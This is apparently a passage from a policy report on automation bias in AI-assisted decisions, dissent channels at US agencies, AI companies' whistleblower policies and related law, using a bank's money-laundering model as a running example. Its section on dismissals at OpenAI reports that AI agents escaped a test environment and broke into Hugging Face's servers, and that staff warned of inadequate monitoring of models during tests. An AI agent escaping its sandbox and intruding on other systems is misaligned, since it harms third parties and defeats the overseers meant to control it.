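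Explanations help more when the expert can check them against what she already knows. In one experiment with radiology cases, physicians diagnosed more accurately when a language model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer or a list of possible diagnoses. The review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine describes another study in which explanations of uncertain recommendations helped experts but not non-experts.

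An approval is particularly hard to explain in a way that someone can check. The explanation "no unusual transfers" may be true of the transfers the model checked, but the analyst can't tell from it that the furniture importer's customers don't sell furniture. A list of facts the model did not use might help her more than the reasons given for clearing the account.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, interpret a system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. The duty applies as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

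Awareness is a modest goal, since Skitka's warning to students did not reduce their omission errors. Article 14 doesn't require a company to hide the model's verdicts, add known bad cases or measure how often reviewers catch the model's errors. It comes closest to requiring independent judgement in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. In most such cases, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

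The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They probably wouldn't cover the bank's model, because the list doesn't include a bank's own monitoring for money laundering.

### Which designs have the best evidence?

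An analyst may agree with a wrong approval because she believes it, because she keeps her doubt private or because she never noticed the problem. The table ranks the designs by how good the evidence is that they would help her catch a model's mistakes:

| Design | What it mainly treats | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Known bad cases** | Not noticing | Large effect of rarity, repeated with trained screeners, but without AI approvals | Unrealistic cases |
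| **2. Judging first** | Belief, and not noticing if she must open the file | Less reliance on AI, but no clear gain in overall accuracy | Entrenched first errors |
| **3. Reliability cues** | Belief | One randomised trial with physicians | Rejecting correct advice |
| **4. Withheld verdicts** | Private doubt, and belief in weak advice | A mathematical argument and an online game without penalties | Lost information |
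| **5. Explanations** | Belief | Many experiments with conflicting results | More trust in wrong advice |

The order of the first two is debatable. Researchers have tested judging first with experts and real AI systems, but they have not tested known bad cases that way. However, the radiologists who judged first caught hardly any more of the findings the AI missed, and those misses are the errors that matter in an automated approval.

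A bank could also use known bad cases to test the other designs on its own staff. It could randomly assign half of its analysts to judge accounts before seeing the verdict, then compare the share of bad cases each group flags. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 70%, it would need about 350 known bad cases in each group, and more if analysts differ widely in skill. A low rate wouldn't show whether an analyst had missed the problem or kept quiet about it, so the bank would still have to ask her in confidence what she had thought.

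## Which channels protect people who dissent, and do they work?

If a supervisor releases the furniture importer's account without an inquiry, the analyst who flagged it can drop the matter or take it to somebody else. A dissent channel lets her formally record her disagreement and get an answer outside the ordinary chain of command. Some US government agencies have run such channels for decades, and AI companies have recently published similar rules. On paper, most of them protect people who raise a reasonable concern that proves wrong. But people rarely use formal channels, and there is little good evidence on what happens to those who do.

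### Nuclear regulators, diplomats and NASA

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has two formal processes for dissent. An employee who helps to write or review a draft document can file a non-concurrence, which records her disagreement before the agency settles its position. The NRC says the main purpose of the non-concurrence process is to ensure that managers hear, understand and consider a differing view. After the agency has settled its position, employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion. People with relevant knowledge who had no part in the decision then review the opinion.

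Under the NRC's rules, employees can also take safety concerns to the agency's Inspector General, Congress or the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. They can do so whether or not they use the internal process first.

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagree with US foreign policy. A diplomat sends a message to the Policy Planning staff, who pass it to the Secretary of State and other senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”*, the staff have two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply. An older edition of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* makes ambassadors responsible for protecting the channel's users from "any penalty, reprisal, or recrimination".

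NASA strengthened its rules after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch, and engineers had asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The investigation board found that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe. An automated approval can reverse the burden of proof in the same way, because the account stays open unless the analyst makes a case against it.

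NASA now lets members of a project team formally dissent from a decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their separate reasoning and what each recommends. The next level of management decides, and the decision goes into the project's records. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of NASA. The joint document would be useful at a bank too, since a later reader could see whether the analyst and her supervisor disagreed about the facts of the importer's transfers or only about how to interpret them.

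### How often people use the channels

The NRC had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees for most of the period from 2007 to 2019, but a chart it published shows that staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any of those years. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) counts 404 Dissent Channel messages in the State Department's retired records. If those cover most of the channel's history, diplomats sent eight or nine a year on average. By comparison, the bank's analyst raised 212 flags from one batch of accounts.

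Low use could mean that colleagues settle most disagreements by talking, that people are afraid to file, or that they think filing is pointless. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, supports the last two explanations, since many employees feared retaliation and many called the channels a waste of time. Some users said managers had punished them, while others said nobody had. The group found few public examples of a channel that changed a policy or led officials to reconsider one seriously.

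Its report doesn't give a rate of retaliation, and people who feel mistreated may be more willing to talk to a watchdog. The small number of public successes is also weak evidence that the channels fail, because agencies keep many of these disagreements confidential. In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul warned in a dissent message, which later became public, that the city could fall soon after American troops left. It fell on 15 August. If Kabul had held out, the public would probably never have heard of the message.

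A better study would compare the careers of people who filed dissents with those of similar colleagues who didn't, but it would take years to collect enough cases. Suppose 10% of staff are normally promoted in a given year, and filing a dissent halves that chance. Researchers would need about 240 filers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even with an unlimited comparison group. At 25 filings a year, that would take nearly ten years.

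Formal protection also can't stop senior people from making their displeasure known, which can warn other dissenters even if nobody is punished. In January 2017, about 1,000 State Department staff signed a dissent message against President Trump's restrictions on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that diplomats who objected should "either get with the program or they can go".

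An agency that welcomes dissent may still reward only the people who turn out to be right. A directive from the NRC (1999), revised in 2004, bars retaliation "in any form" against people who file differing opinions and provides for recognising those whose opinions led to "significant contributions" to the agency's mission. An engineer whose equally reasonable doubt changed nothing would be protected but not recognised.

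Speed also matters, because an answer that arrives after a plant has restarted or a policy has taken effect may be useless. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, recommended that the NRC handle differing opinions faster, settle more of them without escalation and match the effort spent on each to its importance for safety. The group has an interest in quick licensing, so it may worry more about delay than about a missed hazard. But faster answers would help dissenters too, and an agency that puts less effort into minor disagreements can hear more of them.

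### What AI companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives the most detail about what happens to someone whose concern proves unfounded. It covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm. A person acts in good faith if she reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. She is protected even if she is wrong, unless she knows that her report is false or misleading.

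However, OpenAI's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Suppose an engineer delays a launch for a week over a risk that turns out not to exist, and her manager then gives her a lower rating for poor judgement. He may sincerely believe this is honest feedback. The experiments with audit seniors suggest that many managers would rate her higher if she had found a problem, even though they don't intend to punish her for speaking up. A ban on retaliation is therefore much better suited to preventing deliberate revenge than to preventing the outcome effect.

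OpenAI also handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigates credible allegations and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into retaliation, to ask how colleagues have treated them. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

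This makes sense for many disagreements, because a compliance officer can't easily decide whether a model is safe. But the employee may learn only that the right people considered her concern.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made less of their rules public. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes it as only part of Anthropic's whistleblowing rules. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies.

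The companies had described their rules a month earlier in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table combines those answers with the published policies:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules the public can read** | A full policy, dated January 2026 | A policy on breaches of its scaling policy, published December 2025 | Google's code of conduct |
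| **Covers safety concerns that break no rule** | Yes | Yes, according to the survey | Yes, according to the survey |
| **Protects a reasonable concern that proves wrong** | Yes, unless the person knew it was false | Yes, according to the survey | Yes, according to the survey |
| **Set procedure for investigating retaliation** | Not selected in the survey | Yes, according to the survey | Yes, according to the survey |
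| **Specific remedies for victims of retaliation** | Not selected in the survey | Not selected in the survey | Not selected in the survey |

The last row concerns remedies such as compensation or getting a job back. All three companies said they prohibit retaliation, but none reported a policy setting out what it would do for an employee who had already suffered it. The survey relies on companies' own accounts, so it can't show how they treat people in practice. In the same index, the Future of Life Institute (2025) notes past disputes at OpenAI over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising the company, and repeated conflicts at Google with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

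An employee may also be unable to enforce these promises. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, points out that most American technology workers are employed "at will", so their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Unless a company's policy is part of the employment contract, an employee may have no legal claim if the company breaks it.

AIWI also cites research finding that more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this. If 95% of all whistleblowers start by telling their employer, for example, a 90% share of retaliation cases would mean internal reporters were under-represented. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people reported by each route and suffered no retaliation.

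### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation, and Balesni says he worked on OpenAI's response.

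OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

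NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes separate accounts from the researchers. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property. Korbak said the company told him only that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

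ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that Korbak considered talking to METR his job. In a joint letter, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

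Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs, which they deny. It also reports that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, so the company may have been unusually worried about leaks.

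Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people who work on security use them routinely so that a stolen phone reveals less. OpenAI may also have had good evidence that it can't publish without exposing more confidential material.

The public still doesn't know what information the researchers shared, whether the recipients had permission to see it, or whether OpenAI has kept other employees who did the same thing. The last would help most in working out the motive. OpenAI's explanation is strong if it routinely fires people who handle information this way when they talk to suppliers, but the researchers' explanation becomes more likely if it usually gives them a warning. Both explanations could also be partly right, because an employer may look harder for violations by people it finds troublesome.

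OpenAI's written policy doesn't resolve the dispute either. It protects people who report in good faith to regulators, the police, Congress and other public authorities, but METR and Redwood Research aren't public authorities. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and use of unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. An employee could therefore break the rules by raising a valid safety concern with a nonprofit. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI had chosen the answer that it "broadly" protected outside disclosure. The question mentioned journalists and civil-society groups, but OpenAI's explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

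Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October to explain what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. According to Constantin, their letter also describes a warning from months before the Hugging Face break-in, when two employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the two employees easily reached people with authority but did not get the monitoring they wanted.

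Staff who know exactly which rule a dismissed colleague broke can avoid breaking it. If they can only guess whether the company objected to her messages or her opinions, cautious staff may avoid sending similar messages or voicing similar opinions, even if every dismissal was justified.

### Doubt from outside the company

People outside a company can also question its judgement. Anthropic says it will publish reports on the overall risk from its models, and that it aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them.

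METR was assessing the evidence, so it could agree with a conclusion and still object to the support for it, even though it had no finding of harm to report. Someone reviewing a model's approvals usually can't express that view, because she can only let the account through or flag it. A bank could add a third response, such as "probably sound, but the file doesn't establish it". If many analysts chose it for small importers, the bank would learn that it needed better information about those businesses, without any analyst having to accuse a customer.

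Outside reviewers can write more freely than employees because the company can't demote them, but they still depend on it for access. METR and Redwood Research called their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in "brief", according to NPR. Under Anthropic's stated aim, the company keeps some choice over who reviews its reports and what they see.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company has broken the law's requirements or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

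The danger must be very large, however. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An investigator who feared that one ChatGPT user might attack a school would probably fall outside that part of the law. SB 53 also protects an employee only if she tells the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers, or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem, which excludes METR and journalists.

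If she sues, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons anyway. That rule helps in cases like the one at OpenAI, where employer and employee give different reasons for a dismissal and the employer holds most of the records. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

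The European Union's whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has a similar test. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, so an honest mistake does not remove the protection. An employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and tell the person how it is responding within three months. If the person suffers harm after reporting, the law presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

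The directive covers breaches of certain EU laws, which now include the AI Act, but not every worry about a lawful product. Going public is riskier than reporting to an authority. According to OpenAI's summary of the rules for its European staff, the law may protect public disclosure if earlier reports brought no proper action, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities seem likely to expose the person to retaliation or let someone destroy the evidence.

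These laws would seldom protect the bank's analyst. When she flags the importer, she is doing her job, not accusing her employer of anything. Her supervisor can usually release the account lawfully, and a slightly lower performance rating in December would be hard to trace to a flag she raised in March.

### A channel for everyday doubts

A formal complaint is too expensive for most of the analyst's flags. At the costs used throughout (1 for a needless inquiry, 99 for a missed bad account), a formal review that costs *K* when the account is sound is worth holding if the probability of a problem, *p*, satisfies

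$$99p > K(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{K}{99 + K}$$

The accounts she flags have a 5.7% chance of a problem on average, so formally reviewing a typical one is worthwhile only if the review costs less than about six ordinary inquiries. A panel that interviews both sides and writes a decision would probably cost more. Even for the importer, where she saw a one-in-four chance of a problem, a review would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 33 ordinary inquiries.

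A less demanding channel could give her the right to send a limited number of released accounts to investigators outside her supervisor's team. She wouldn't have to argue that he was wrong, and the investigators would carry out an ordinary inquiry. Suppose he releases everything she flags, and she sends on only the accounts she thinks have at least a 9.2% chance of a problem. By the earlier calculation, she would send about 28 accounts from a pile of 10,000, and six of them would be bad. The bank would gain about 560, more than half of what it would gain by investigating all 330 or so accounts above the 1% threshold.

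The limit would keep the second team from receiving too many weak suspicions and encourage her to choose carefully. Its main weakness is that she must still be willing to go around her supervisor 28 times. Automatic forwarding may make this easier. For example, the bank could send the second team every released flag that she rated above a set probability. Then nobody would have to decide to challenge him, although she could still avoid trouble by understating the probability.

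Formal dissent would still be useful for problems that affect more than one account. The NRC separates objections to a draft from objections to a settled position, and a bank could make a similar distinction. The analyst would use the quick route for the importer, but she would file a formal objection with examples if she thought the model regularly cleared importers on too little evidence, or that her supervisor ignored nearly every flag. She might be only 5% sure about each account but much surer about the pattern, which would affect enough accounts to justify a panel's time.

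The bank would also have to close the gap that OpenAI's policy leaves for performance management. It could bar supervisors from lowering an analyst's rating because a flag turned up no problem, unless a reviewer who didn't know the result had judged her reasons poor. The bank could still correct someone who flags accounts carelessly.

Finally, she needs an answer, even if it is one line long. A reply such as "Invoices checked, goods delivered" would help her judge the next small importer she sees. If the file were closed without a reply, she would have to guess whether anyone had looked at it.
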